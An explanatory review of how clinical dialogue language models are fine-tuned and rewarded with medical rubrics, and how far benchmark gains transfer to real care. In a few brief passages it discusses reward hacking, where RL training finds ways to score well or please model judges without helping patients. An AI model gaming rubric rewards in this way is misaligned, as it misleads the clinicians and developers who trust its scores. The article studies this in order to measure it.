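# Training language models on clinical dialogue: when gains on held-out tests carry over to real practice

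## How clinical dialogue models are trained and tested

A clinical dialogue model is a large language model trained further to talk with patients, or to answer health questions from patients and clinicians. A large language model writes text by predicting one word (or piece of a word) after another, and general-purpose models already contain a good deal of textbook medicine. The further training uses medical conversations, some real and many written by other models. Developers then test the model on cases they kept out of the training, and it usually scores higher than it did before. Judging from those scores whether it would also do better with a patient in a clinic requires some knowledge of how the training works and what the tests measure.

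### Exam questions and consultations

For a long time, the usual medical tests for language models were exam questions. MedQA, a widely used set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, presents a written case and a list of possible answers. The case already includes the facts that matter, which a clinician in a consultation would have to pick out while interviewing the patient.

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on training a model through simulated consultations, includes a case that shows the difference. Wendi, 33, has swollen lips that began swelling late the night before and are getting worse. She has no hives or itching and has eaten nothing new, but she suspects an allergy. When the doctor asks what medicines she takes, she says only "a blood pressure pill". The pill is lisinopril, which she started two weeks earlier. It is an ACE inhibitor,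 a class of drugs that can make the lips, tongue and throat swell. The diagnosis and treatment both depend on the name of the pill. The treatment is to stop the drug and go to an emergency department in case the swelling reaches the airway.

A language model plays Wendi, a patient taking lisinopril, and is instructed not to name the drug in reply to a general question about her medical history. The model under training, which plays the doctor, has to ask which pill she takes. In the printed transcript, it first checks her breathing and tongue, asks about rashes and whether she takes anything for blood pressure, and then asks for the drug's exact name. An exam version of the case would mention lisinopril in the description and test whether the candidate knows its side effect.

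CRAFT-MD, a benchmark (a standard test that any research group can run), gives a model matched cases either as a complete written description or as a conversation with a simulated patient. Liévin and colleagues ran it on Gemini 3.5 Flash, the Google model from which they started training. The model named the right diagnosis 81.3% of the time when given the written case, but 58.1% when it had to question the patient first. With multiple-choice options the gap was smaller, at 94.2% against 82.4%. The model's medical knowledge was the same in both conditions, so the 23-point drop without options came from the questioning. Either the model never asked for a fact, or it failed to put the answers together, or the simulated patient did not pass the fact on. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 benchmarks, likewise separates exam-style tests from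 newer practice-based ones, in which the model has to cope with incomplete information and uncertainty.

### Two ways of training

The *base model* is the model before the clinical training under study. Elsewhere in machine learning, the term often means, more narrowly, a model that can continue a text but has not yet learned to hold a conversation. In clinical studies, most base models are finished chat models, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, that could discuss symptoms competently before being trained on consultations.

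*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model on example conversations, each paired with the reply that should follow. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word in the example more probable. It repeats this for each word in thousands of replies. If the doctors in the examples ask which blood pressure pill a patient takes, the model becomes more likely to ask. It also becomes more likely to skip the question if they skip it, because the basic procedure doesn't check whether an example is good.

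Shi, Yang and colleagues drew training examples from HealthCareMagic-100k, a collection of about 100,000 medical questions and answers (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026). The KMed team at the South Korean company NAVER instead used another language model, Kimi-K3, to write example answers to 50,000 simulated queries from clinicians (*KMed-31B Technical Report*, 2026).

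In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model learns from its own attempts instead of example replies. It writes several replies to the same conversation, or conducts several whole consultations with the same simulated patient. Each attempt receives a score, and training makes the choices in better attempts more probable and those in worse attempts less probable. The model can find a line of questioning this way that no example contained, but it can also find a way to score well that doesn't help patients, so the source of the score matters a great deal.

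When a question has one right answer, a program can compare the model's answer with the key, as NAVER's team did for exam questions and diagnoses. There is no key for a reply to a worried patient, so developers score it with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, and a *judge*, a language model that decides whether the reply meets each criterion. In Wendi's case, a reply might gain points for finding out the name of the drug and for sending her to an emergency department, and lose points for telling her to wait and see. Some rubrics are written by doctors and others by models. For KMed-31B, Kimi-K3 also wrote the rubrics, one for each of 10,000 training conversations, working from the conversation alone.

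A *simulated patient*, such as Wendi, is a language model given a case description and instructed to answer as the patient would. A clinical dialogue model can practise tens of thousands of consultations this way without risk to anyone, but the simulated patient behaves only as its instructions and its own training lead it to.

Developers often use both methods, SFT first and RL afterwards. That was the order for the part of KMed-31B that handles open-ended questions.

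### Held-out tests

A *held-out test* is a set of cases that the developer keeps out of training and uses only to measure the result. It is meant to catch memorisation, because a model that had only stored the right response to one patient would do no better with the next.

Held-out cases can still closely resemble the training cases, so researchers distinguish *in-domain* tests, which draw cases from the same source as the training cases, from *out-of-domain* tests, which use another source, specialty or format. For their in-domain tests, Liévin and colleagues generated 400 new cases with the same software that had produced the training cases, and replaced any whose wording was too close to an existing one. They also used the same marking scheme that had supplied the training score. They acknowledge that a gain on these cases therefore mainly shows that the model learned to raise its training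 score, and they treat the out-of-domain tests as their main evidence.

Out-of-domain tests differ in how far they are from the training domain. One of the paper's out-of-domain tests consists of 300 cases from oncology, a specialty absent from the training, but its simulated patients have the same design as the training patients. CRAFT-MD is further from the training domain because it has its own cases, patient simulator and scoring.

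### HealthBench

Many studies in this field report results on HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message from the user. The model under test writes the next reply, and a judge model (GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's setup) grades it against a rubric specific to that conversation. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries developed the rubrics' 48,562 criteria. The median conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which takes the figure from the HealthBench paper and its public release.

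A model generated most of the conversations, and 85% are in English. Liu and Liu found that they are short, averaging 108 words, with a quarter at 18 words or fewer. They fall into seven themes, including emergencies, global health, and conversations where the model should ask for missing information. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context, and whether the reply follows the user's instructions.

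Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The judge decides which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the sum of their points divided by the largest positive total available, with the reported result floored at zero. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia is bleeding into a joint, that the clotting treatment has not worked, and that the blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician in the first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids, and 8 for specific doses of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help at all. The reply in the example mentions only fluids, so it gets −3 out of a possible 25. Opening with an instruction to call the intensive care team would have raised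 that to 17 out of 25, or 0.68. A doctor might well agree that one sentence should make that much difference, but it also means that a model can gain a lot on this test by learning when to produce a certain kind of sentence.

OpenAI also published two smaller versions. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations on which the models of the time did badly. HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that several physicians had agreed on, 34 in all, and covers the 3,671 conversations to which at least one of them applies. (A later companion test, HealthBench Professional, adjusts its scores for the length of the reply, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes.)

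OpenAI reported that the judge agreed with physicians between 55% and 75% of the time, and that physicians agreed with each other over the same range. The judge can therefore be trusted about as far as a second doctor, but doctors often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 decisions by physicians on whether a reply met a consensus criterion. The physicians, usually two of them, split in 22.5% of cases. Differences in how harshly individual physicians graded explain little of this. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. Even missing context accounts for only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Still, Wendi's opening message is the sort of text on which doctors would differ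 about what a good reply contains.

HealthBench scores also depend on the judge. *MedPsy* (2026), a paper on small medical models, scored five models with three judges. Scores were lower with stricter judges, but the models' ranking stayed the same. HealthBench scores are therefore most comparable when they come from the same judge. Shi and colleagues name GPT-4 as their judge, while OpenAI used GPT-4.1, so comparing their figures with OpenAI's would be unwise.

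When OpenAI launched HealthBench, it reported that its newest models outscored physicians who had written replies to the same conversations. *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, in The Decoder, includes OpenAI's caveat that doctors do not normally answer medical questions in the style of a chat, and that the format may suit a model better than doctors. HealthBench also scores only one reply to a fixed conversation. A model could earn points for asking Wendi the name of her pill, but she would never answer, so the test could not show how the model would have responded if she had said "lisinopril".

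### Four levels of transfer

*Transfer* means that a gain from training persists under conditions that differ from those in training. Studies of clinical dialogue models test for it at four levels. The third is blinded rating, in which clinicians compare replies or whole consultations without knowing which model produced each one.

| Level | Where the gain appears | A question this can answer | A question this cannot answer |
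|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New cases from the same source | Does the model ask for the drug's name when a new patient, built the way Wendi was, holds it back? | Does it still ask when another group has written the patients and the marking scheme? |
| 2 | Other benchmarks | Does it reach the right diagnosis more often on another group's cases? | Would a doctor who read the whole consultation think the advice safe? |
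| 3 | Blinded clinicians' ratings | Do doctors prefer the trained model's consultation to the base model's? | Would a frightened person with swollen lips give the same answers as the simulated patient, and then go to hospital? |
| 4 | Real patients | Do patients who use the model get the right care more often than patients who do not? | Would the base model have done just as well, if no patient in the study used it? |

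A gain at one level does not imply a gain at the next, because each step removes something the training may have relied on. The second level uses different cases and a different marking scheme from the first. At the third, doctors replace the automatic marking, and at the fourth, a person replaces the simulated patient.

Problems can appear as early as the second level, where one benchmark score may rise while another falls. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* cites a project called ConRub-Med, which applied RL with rubrics to the open model Qwen3-32B. The model's score on HealthBench Hard rose from 9.46 to 33.17 (out of 100), but its accuracy on MedXpertQA Text, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, fell from 22.41 to 17.55. A developer who ran only HealthBench would have had no reason to suspect a loss. NAVER's team found the same trade-off when it fine-tuned its own base model on consultation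 dialogues, even with exam questions mixed into the training data. It then trained a separate specialist model for each type of task and merged them, and the resulting KMed-31B kept or slightly improved its multiple-choice scores.

### Comparison with the base model

The gain from training is the difference between the trained model's score and its base model's score on the same cases, with the same judge and the same *harness* (the prompts, tools and fixed steps within which a model runs). KMed-31B scored 51.48 on HealthBench Hard when it wrote out its reasoning before replying, while its base model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, scored 23.80. Without written reasoning, the scores were 41.87 and 22.95. Training therefore added about 28 points with written reasoning and 19 without it, so a study that reported only one mode would give a rather different impression of the method than a study that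 reported only the other.

KMed-31B also had the highest HealthBench Hard score of all the models in NAVER's comparison, including commercial ones. That is useful to a hospital choosing a model, but it is poor evidence about the effect of the training, because the other models also differ from KMed-31B in size, design and the rest of their development. A strong base model with useless clinical training could still outscore a weak one with excellent training. NAVER's team provided better evidence by applying the same recipe to a second base model, Qwen3.8-27B, and both of its HealthBench scores rose as well.

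Even a clean comparison of this kind measures only the combined effect of all the training. For KMed-31B, that includes SFT, two rounds of RL with rubrics, further RL on exam questions and diagnoses, and the final merging of the specialists. Measuring what one round of RL contributed would require testing the model just before and just after that round.

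## Fine-tuning on clinical conversations: what the model copies

A model trained by supervised fine-tuning copies the habits of whoever speaks as the clinician in its example conversations, so what it learns depends heavily on where those conversations come from.

### Predicting the clinician's next words

To turn a consultation into training examples, a developer cuts the transcript just before one of the clinician's turns. Everything before the cut becomes the context, and the clinician's turn becomes the target. A long consultation can yield many pairs. To train AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's research system for diagnostic conversation, Tu, Palepu and colleagues sampled about three doctor turns at random from each dialogue, ignoring any shorter than 30 characters (*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, 2024). They also sampled about three patient turns, because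 the same model had to learn to play patients.

The model assigns a probability to the first word of the target, then to the second word given the first, and so on to the end. The *loss*, the number that training tries to make smaller, adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

loss = −log P(w₁ | c) − log P(w₂ | c, w₁) − … − log P(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here c is the context and w₁ to wₙ are the words of the clinician's reply. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) gives the loss for a whole training set as the same quantity summed over every pair of context and reply.

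Suppose that Wendi, the patient with swollen lips, mentions "a blood pressure pill", and the doctor in the recording replies "Which one?" If the model gives "Which" a probability of 0.2 and "one" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 1.61 + 0.69 = 2.30. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.62. If the doctor had instead missed the clue and said "Any allergies?", training would make that reply more probable in the same way. The formula doesn't include the diagnosis or what happened to the patient. It also gives every word the same weight regardless of clinical importance, so the name of a drug counts as much as "hello".

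Real training data mixes good and bad replies, and a model that imitates it can drop the occasional lapses but will keep the common ones. Suppose that, of 100 recorded doctors at this same point in the conversation, 30 ask for the name of the pill and 70 move on to allergies. The average loss is lowest when the model gives the question about the pill a probability of 30%. A model that picks its replies in proportion to their probabilities will then ask about the pill three times in ten, and one that always picks the most likely reply will never ask. If 70 of the doctors had asked, the second model would ask every time and so do better than the average doctor in the recordings.

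SFT also never shows the model what its own questions lead to. If the model would have asked Wendi about insect stings but the doctor asked something else, training makes the model's question less probable, and the transcript continues with her answer to the doctor, so it contains no answer about stings. In use, though, the model's own questions become part of the context, so one poor question can lead to an exchange unlike anything in the training data. Machine-learning researchers call this exposure bias. *Conversation Forests* (2025) makes a similar objection to several popular RL methods, whose standard forms also train on single replies to isolated prompts.

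### Recordings and expert writing

Recordings from clinics are the most direct source of examples. Tu and colleagues licensed 98,919 transcripts of US visits with more than 1,000 clinicians over ten years. They note that even a collection of this size misses many conditions, and that the text is full of interruptions, slang, sarcasm and references to things the reader can't see.

Information missing from the recording may be the bigger problem for a text-based model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, collected 110 consultations from rural clinics and urban health centres in 11 Chinese provinces. In 39.1% of them, the clinician physically examined the patient, for example by listening to the chest or taking blood pressure. If a doctor listens to a patient's chest and then says "it's bronchitis", the transcript may omit what the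 doctor heard. A model trained to reproduce that line would then learn to give a diagnosis without the finding that justified it.

The care in recordings can also be poor. Primary care physicians rated the same 110 consultations at 2.86 out of 5 for diagnosis and 2.68 for ordering tests. Consultations from a Chinese telemedicine platform scored 2.30 and 2.29. These ratings may be somewhat harsh, since a doctor who reached a sound conclusion without explaining it aloud would get little credit. But Li and colleagues suspect the clinicians who agreed to be recorded gave better care than average.

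Written replies raise the same difficulty. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* describes a model tuned on local doctors' answers to their patients. Experts found its replies concise and more typical of a primary care physician than ChatGPT's, which they called robot-like. But ChatGPT's replies had the highest average ratings, and the quality of the local data limited the tuned model. A second version, also tuned on an open dataset augmented with GPT-3.5, did significantly better. SFT on local replies trains a model to sound like a local doctor, but not necessarily to answer well.

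Experts can write better examples, but only in small numbers. Alongside its nearly 99,000 transcripts, AMIE's training data included expert reasoning for 191 exam questions, expert answers to 64 health questions and 65 clinician-written summaries. Experts can write less if they set the standard and a model writes the examples. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* for a related task, writing a clinic note from a consultation. They discarded the reference notes in their dataset because the quality varied so much. A panel of physicians agreed on a format, and Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote new notes to fit it. They trained their own model with SFT and RL, and 92.8% of blinded physicians' ratings of its notes were acceptable or better. That figure is for the finished model, so it doesn't show how much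 the better notes contributed.

### Simulated dialogues and AMIE

The third source is a pair of models playing doctor and patient. Tu and colleagues used it to cover conditions that their recordings lacked. In each round they generated 11,686 dialogues on 5,230 conditions, four for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of the rest.

For each condition, a search engine supplied 60 passages on who gets it, its symptoms and its management. PaLM 2, AMIE's base model, filtered out the irrelevant ones, and AMIE wrote patient descriptions from the rest. AMIE then played a patient with the description, a doctor with no prior information, and a moderator that decided when the conversation was over. Another copy, acting as critic, was given the true diagnosis and commented on the doctor's empathy, on repetitive questions and on whether the questioning was leading towards the right answer.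 The doctor then started again with the same patient, keeping the earlier conversation in its context. After two rounds of feedback, the improved dialogue went into the training set, and the newly tuned model played all the parts in the next iteration of the process.

The simulated doctor had advantages that no real doctor has. By its last attempt, it had already interviewed the same patient and received advice from a critic that had the correct answer. A model that copies its questions could learn to focus on a diagnosis before the patient has given any reason to suspect it. In *Note2Chat*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found a related fault in dialogues they generated with GPT-4o, where the doctor sometimes inferred symptoms that the patient hadn't yet mentioned. They added a second model to find and rewrite these passages.

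In text consultations with actors playing 149 patients, specialists rated AMIE above primary care physicians on 28 of 32 measures. This comparison with doctors can't show what the simulated dialogues added to PaLM 2. An analysis by Tu and colleagues suggests that AMIE's lead did not come from better questioning. AMIE was about as accurate when it made its diagnoses from the physicians' conversations as when it used its own, and it was more accurate than the physicians in both cases.

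Google changed both the dialogues and the training for a version of AMIE that follows patients over several visits. According to the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (*Nature*, 2026), Gemini 1.5 Pro first rewrote the older dialogues. For each real transcript, it outlined what the doctor and patient had discussed, then wrote a new conversation suited to online chat, with a warmer doctor, no physical examination and clear next steps at the end. In one original, the doctor fires off short questions about a patient's bladder surgery. In the new version, the doctor introduces itself as AMIE, sympathises, and asks when the symptoms began and what set them off. The model therefore learns to copy Gemini's wording, although the real clinicians still largely determine which medical topics come up.

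Google also generated dialogues covering up to three visits per patient. Gemini wrote a patient description, then an outline of each visit, and then the conversation. It wrote both sides of the conversation in a single pass, then criticised and revised the result. An automatic filter discarded any dialogue with a serious fault, such as an invented fact or a diagnosis offered too early. The new base model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, learned to predict the doctor's turns, with the earlier visits and any test results in its context.

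For the next stage, RL, Google trained a *reward model*, which predicts how a rater would judge a reply, on 2,043 pairs of replies with human preferences and 2,440 pairs rated by Gemini 1.5 Pro. In 1,573 of the human-preference pairs, AMIE had written one reply and a human expert the other, and Google counted the expert's as better by default. These pairs therefore still taught AMIE to resemble experts. AMIE then wrote replies to a small set of exam questions and to 13,104 conversations that stopped at the patient's latest message. Training reinforced the replies that the reward model scored highly. Even in RL, this version of AMIE wrote one reply at a time and never received the patient's answer.

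### A chatbot tuned on ordinary consultations

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model copies ordinary consultations. The chatbot, PreA, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. It interviews patients before they see a hospital specialist and writes a report with the history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The team worked with patients, carers, nurses, community health workers and doctors to shape its behaviour, mainly through prompts and surrounding software.

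The team had reason to distrust local recordings before making the comparison. In *Why building AI for healthcare requires stakeholders, not just a dataset* (Springer Nature Communities), the researchers quote a community health worker who warned them about training on old conversations: "you will just teach it our old problems."

Tao and colleagues recorded 515 primary care consultations in 11 provinces, about half of them in rural areas and 78% in low-income regions. The consultations were short, with mean lengths between 1.55 and 3.98 minutes. The team fine-tuned a copy of PreA on the transcripts, then ran both the original and the fine-tuned version on 300 simulated patients whose profiles five clinicians had checked. Experts rated the reports from 1 to 5 without knowing which version had produced them.

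| Mean rating out of 5 | PreA without extra tuning | PreA tuned on 515 consultations |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Ordering tests | 4.23 | 2.21 |

All three differences were statistically significant (P < 0.001). The tuned version gave no diagnosis for 90 of the 300 patients (30.0%) and did not suggest needed tests for 118 (39.3%). It left out questions that guidelines recommend, sometimes including those about the patient's age and sex. It also picked up an unfriendly tone like the clinicians'.

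Much of this looks like faithful copying. A doctor in a two-minute consultation can see roughly how old the patient is and may prescribe a drug without naming the disease, so the transcript may include neither the age nor the diagnosis. The tuned version's ratings for diagnosis and tests were also not far from the 2.86 and 2.68 that Li and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, reported for consultations in the same provinces. The comparison is rough because Li's raters judged conversations, while the raters here judged reports.

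Copying may not explain the whole fall. Tao and colleagues point out that where the fine-tuning conflicted with PreA's prompts, the model tended to behave as it had been fine-tuned to. Some of the damage could therefore have occurred because the model stopped following its instructions, whatever the quality of the consultations. A third version, tuned on 515 good consultations of similar length, would have been a useful control, but the experiment had only two. The dataset was also small. More recordings would have given the model a more reliable picture of local practice, but they would not have removed any habits that the doctors shared.

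The test also favoured the untuned version. The team had refined PreA's prompts on 300 other virtual patients from the same set, and the experts who rated the final reports came from the panels that had guided the refinement. The test cases therefore resembled those used to refine the prompts, while the recorded consultations came from a quite different source. Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, considers the simulation the least rigorous part of the paper and thinks it only suggests a hypothesis. Basu reads it as evidence against naive tuning on raw local data, not against training on well-chosen dialogues. That seems right, although a fall of more than two points on a five-point scale is too large to dismiss. No real patient used the tuned version, because the team took the untuned one into its randomized trial.

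### What better dialogues can change

Zhou and colleagues started from better material: hospital notes, which record what a clinician thought worth writing down about a patient and are far easier to obtain than recorded conversations. They used notes on 4,972 patients from MIMIC-IV, a US hospital database, covering ten conditions such as pneumonia, heart failure and asthma. GPT-4o turned each note into a consultation, guided by a decision tree that linked findings to possible diagnoses. The doctor in these dialogues therefore asks about what a real clinician had recorded.

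The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested it on 500 patients kept out of training. The fine-tuned model's first-choice diagnosis was right for 53.0% of them, compared with 38.8% for the base model. It also uncovered 30.1% of the findings in the notes, up from 15.7%. Supervised fine-tuning alone produced these gains.

Zhou and colleagues then addressed a weakness of the generated dialogues, in which nearly every question drew a useful answer. They had the tuned model interview simulated patients, kept the conversations that reached the right diagnosis and uncovered the most findings, and trained on those too. Accuracy rose to 62.8%, and the share of findings uncovered rose to 39.2%. They attribute the gains to the more realistic, imperfect conversations. Selecting conversations by their outcome may have mattered just as much, since ordinary SFT trains the model to imitate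 every conversation in the data, however it turned out.

A final stage trained the model to prefer its better conversations to its worse ones. The model then uncovered 55.4% of the findings, but its average conversation grew from 15.8 turns to 27.5 and its accuracy fell to 62.0%. A variant summarised the case and planned before each question, and its training compared single questions instead of whole conversations. It reached 70.0% accuracy in an average of 17.3 turns.

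All of these gains are at the first level of transfer. The test patients came from the same database as the training patients and had the same ten conditions. The same model played the patients in the later training stages and in the test, and it also marked the results. Some of the improvement may come from learning which ten diagnoses were likely. Zhou and colleagues compared their model with a practising clinician on 20 cases and found similar performance, but they call this far from conclusive.

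The gains from fine-tuning may largely disappear when the setting changes. Zhou and colleagues also tested DoctorAgent-RL, which other researchers had trained on informal online consultations. It got 35.6% of the diagnoses right, fewer than the untuned Qwen2.5-7B. Zhou and colleagues suggest that online patients don't describe symptoms in the structured way that hospital notes do. DoctorAgent-RL can also name only one diagnosis, so the test format may have lowered its score.

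Google's multi-visit AMIE provides a broader test of rewritten and simulated dialogues. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compares Gemini 1.5 Flash before and after the clinical training, on 100 simulated patients with three visits each. The table gives the percentage of visits that a judge model rated favourably when each model ran with a simple prompt.

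| Criterion | Gemini 1.5 Flash | After AMIE training | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no AMIE training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about family history | 64.3 | 82.0 | 95.0 |
| Asks about medicines | 90.7 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| Names the probable diagnosis | 87.7 | 87.3 | 96.0 |
| Escalates appropriately | 90.3 | 85.0 | 98.0 |
| Gives an appropriate management plan | 77.7 | 69.7 | 95.0 |

The training made the model's patient interviews more thorough but its management plans worse. The same trade-off appeared when Google added the full system's reasoning steps and separate planning component, with the share of appropriate management plans falling from 79.0% to 72.3%. Google accepted the loss because its study with patient actors depended on good conversation. The supplement suggests that the training may have weakened the model's general ability to follow instructions, which would fit what happened to PreA.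 Because the trained version had undergone both SFT and RL, the comparison can't show which caused the gains or losses.

The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no AMIE training, beat both on every criterion in the table. It had an advantage because the same model also played the patients and judged the results, and language models tend to give higher ratings to writing in their own style. Even so, it led the trained model by about 25 points in management planning, and it was also ahead in history-taking, which the dialogues were meant to teach.

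## Rewarding single answers with medical rubrics

Reinforcement learning with a rubric can train a model without the good replies that supervised fine-tuning needs as examples, but a doctor or another model still has to write down what a good reply would contain.

### One round of training

A round starts with a prompt, which here is a conversation that stops at the user's latest message. The model writes several answers to it, eight in most of the studies below, choosing its words partly at random so that the answers differ. The judge then gives a verdict on each criterion for each answer. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, turn these verdicts into a reward in the same way that HealthBench turns them into a score:

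r = (b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + … + bₙpₙ) / P

Here p₁ to pₙ are the points for each criterion, negative where the criterion describes a mistake. Each b is 1 if the answer meets its criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the sum of the positive points.

Suppose Wendi writes that her lips are swollen and that she takes a blood pressure pill. The model produces four answers, A to D, and the rubric has five criteria.

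| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to go to an emergency department | +8 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Asks which blood pressure pill she takes | +6 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Asks about her breathing or tongue | +4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Explains that some of these pills cause swelling | +2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Tells her to wait and see | −8 | yes | no | no | no |
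| **Reward (points out of 20)** | | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Advantage** | | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

The last row comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the RL algorithm behind most of these studies. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The four rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.224, so D's advantage is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.224 = 1.34. The update raises the probability of every word in C and D and lowers the probability of every word in A and B, with larger changes for answers whose advantage is further from zero. A limit on each update keeps any word's probability from changing too much at once. The updated model then writes new answers to the next prompts.

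Training makes Answer B less likely even though it gives Wendi the most important advice, because C and D give the same advice and add something useful. If B had been grouped with three answers like A, training would have made it more likely.

GRPO also assigns credit crudely, giving every word in D the same advantage of 1.34, even in sentences that met no criterion. Over thousands of prompts this mostly averages out, because an irrelevant sentence appears about as often in poor answers as in good ones, while the question about the pill appears mainly in good ones. But training will also reinforce habits that accompany high marks without contributing to them.

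The formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the scale of the reward doesn't affect the advantages. Dividing by P therefore makes no difference, and some developers skip it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a reply for each listed mistake it avoids instead of deducting points for each one it makes. This raises the scores but would leave the advantages in GRPO unchanged.

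The advantages also don't reflect how widely the answers' rewards are spread. Rewards of 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53 give the same four advantages as Wendi's example. One doubtful verdict on a minor criterion can therefore change the model as much as the difference between sending a patient to hospital and telling her to wait.

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. This can happen with hard cases, where none of the eight answers contains the crucial question. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by showing the model parts of the rubric while it writes. At the start of training, one answer in each group gets the whole rubric, one gets none, and the others get something in between. The hints are then phased out. The update treats each answer as if the model had written it without hints, so the model has to learn to do without them. A Qwen3 model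 with 30 billion parameters, trained this way, did about as well as OpenAI's o3 on 500 held-out HealthBench conversations.

### Who writes the criteria

Physicians are the obvious people to write rubrics, and HealthBench already contains tens of thousands of their criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters that physicians write them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 34.8% when it was rewarded using the physicians' rubrics. It scored 35.9% with rubrics that another model wrote while looking at a reference answer, and 32.0% when that model wrote them without the reference answer. When the judge instead marked each answer from 1 to 10 during training, without a rubric, the trained model scored 23.9%.

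So having a rubric mattered more than who wrote it, at least on new cases from the same source. But the comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it ranks the rubrics without showing how much training helped overall. Another limit is that GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. It also gave a single mark based on the whole rubric, which had worked better than the weighted sum in the team's other experiments.

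Other work gives more reason to doubt that models can replace physicians in writing rubrics. *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites a rubric benchmark that found a persistent gap between rubrics written by experts and those written by models, and its own method keeps criteria on which several models agree. However, a gap between two rubrics need not produce an equal gap between the models trained on them. *RubricHub* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B using about 110,000 automatically generated rubrics, and the resulting model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above GPT-5.

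#### Models draft, physicians revise

For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,034 medical questions that real users had put to chatbots, each with two competing answers. Three physicians chose the better answer in each pair, and all three agreed on only 55.2% of the pairs. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric that reflected the majority's choice. One physician proposed changes and a second checked them, until both accepted the result.

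111 physicians spent a total of 632 hours on the project, at a cost of about $15,000. That is a little over five minutes of physician time per question, which leaves little time to rewrite a list of up to 20 criteria. Three-quarters of the rubrics were final after one round.

Even five minutes per question is expensive at scale, so the team condensed recurring criteria into 119 principles. One principle is that when the model can't settle a question without an examination, it should say so and avoid a definite diagnosis. GPT-5.1 classified each new question by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task, then turned the matching principles into a rubric. This added 16,872 questions without a physician reading each one.

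The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small chat model. LLMEval-Med's questions come from health records and expert-written scenarios. Arena-Hard-v2 consists of difficult general prompts.

| Rubrics in training | Questions | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med, reasoning | LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics | Arena-Hard-v2, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 | 15.0 |
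| GPT-5.1's drafts | 7,034 | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 | 34.9 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 7,034 | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 | 39.7 |
| From the principles | 7,034 | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 | 37.0 |
| From the principles, more questions | 23,906 | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 | 41.2 |

All of these tests are out-of-domain in that none supplied the training questions. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, trained on the full set, also improved on all of them, including from 15.0 to 33.4 on HealthBench Hard.

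On HealthBench Hard, the unrevised draft rubrics produced a gain of 16.0 points, compared with 17.7 for the revised rubrics. Revision mattered more on the full HealthBench, where it raised the gain from 6.3 points to 10.4, and on medical reasoning, where only the revised rubrics produced a gain. On safety and ethics, the revised rubrics did slightly worse than the drafts. Physicians also influenced the drafts, because GPT-5.1 wrote them knowing which answer the physicians preferred.

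The largest gain was in creative writing, which medical rubrics hardly cover. The 4B model's score on Arena-Hard-v2's creative writing prompts rose from 13.2 to 61.3. Lyu and colleagues think the training improved general skills such as following the user's intent and organising an answer. The model may also have learned to write the kind of full, orderly answer that model judges score highly. Either way, much of what the model learned was not medicine, and this probably accounts for some of its HealthBench gain too.

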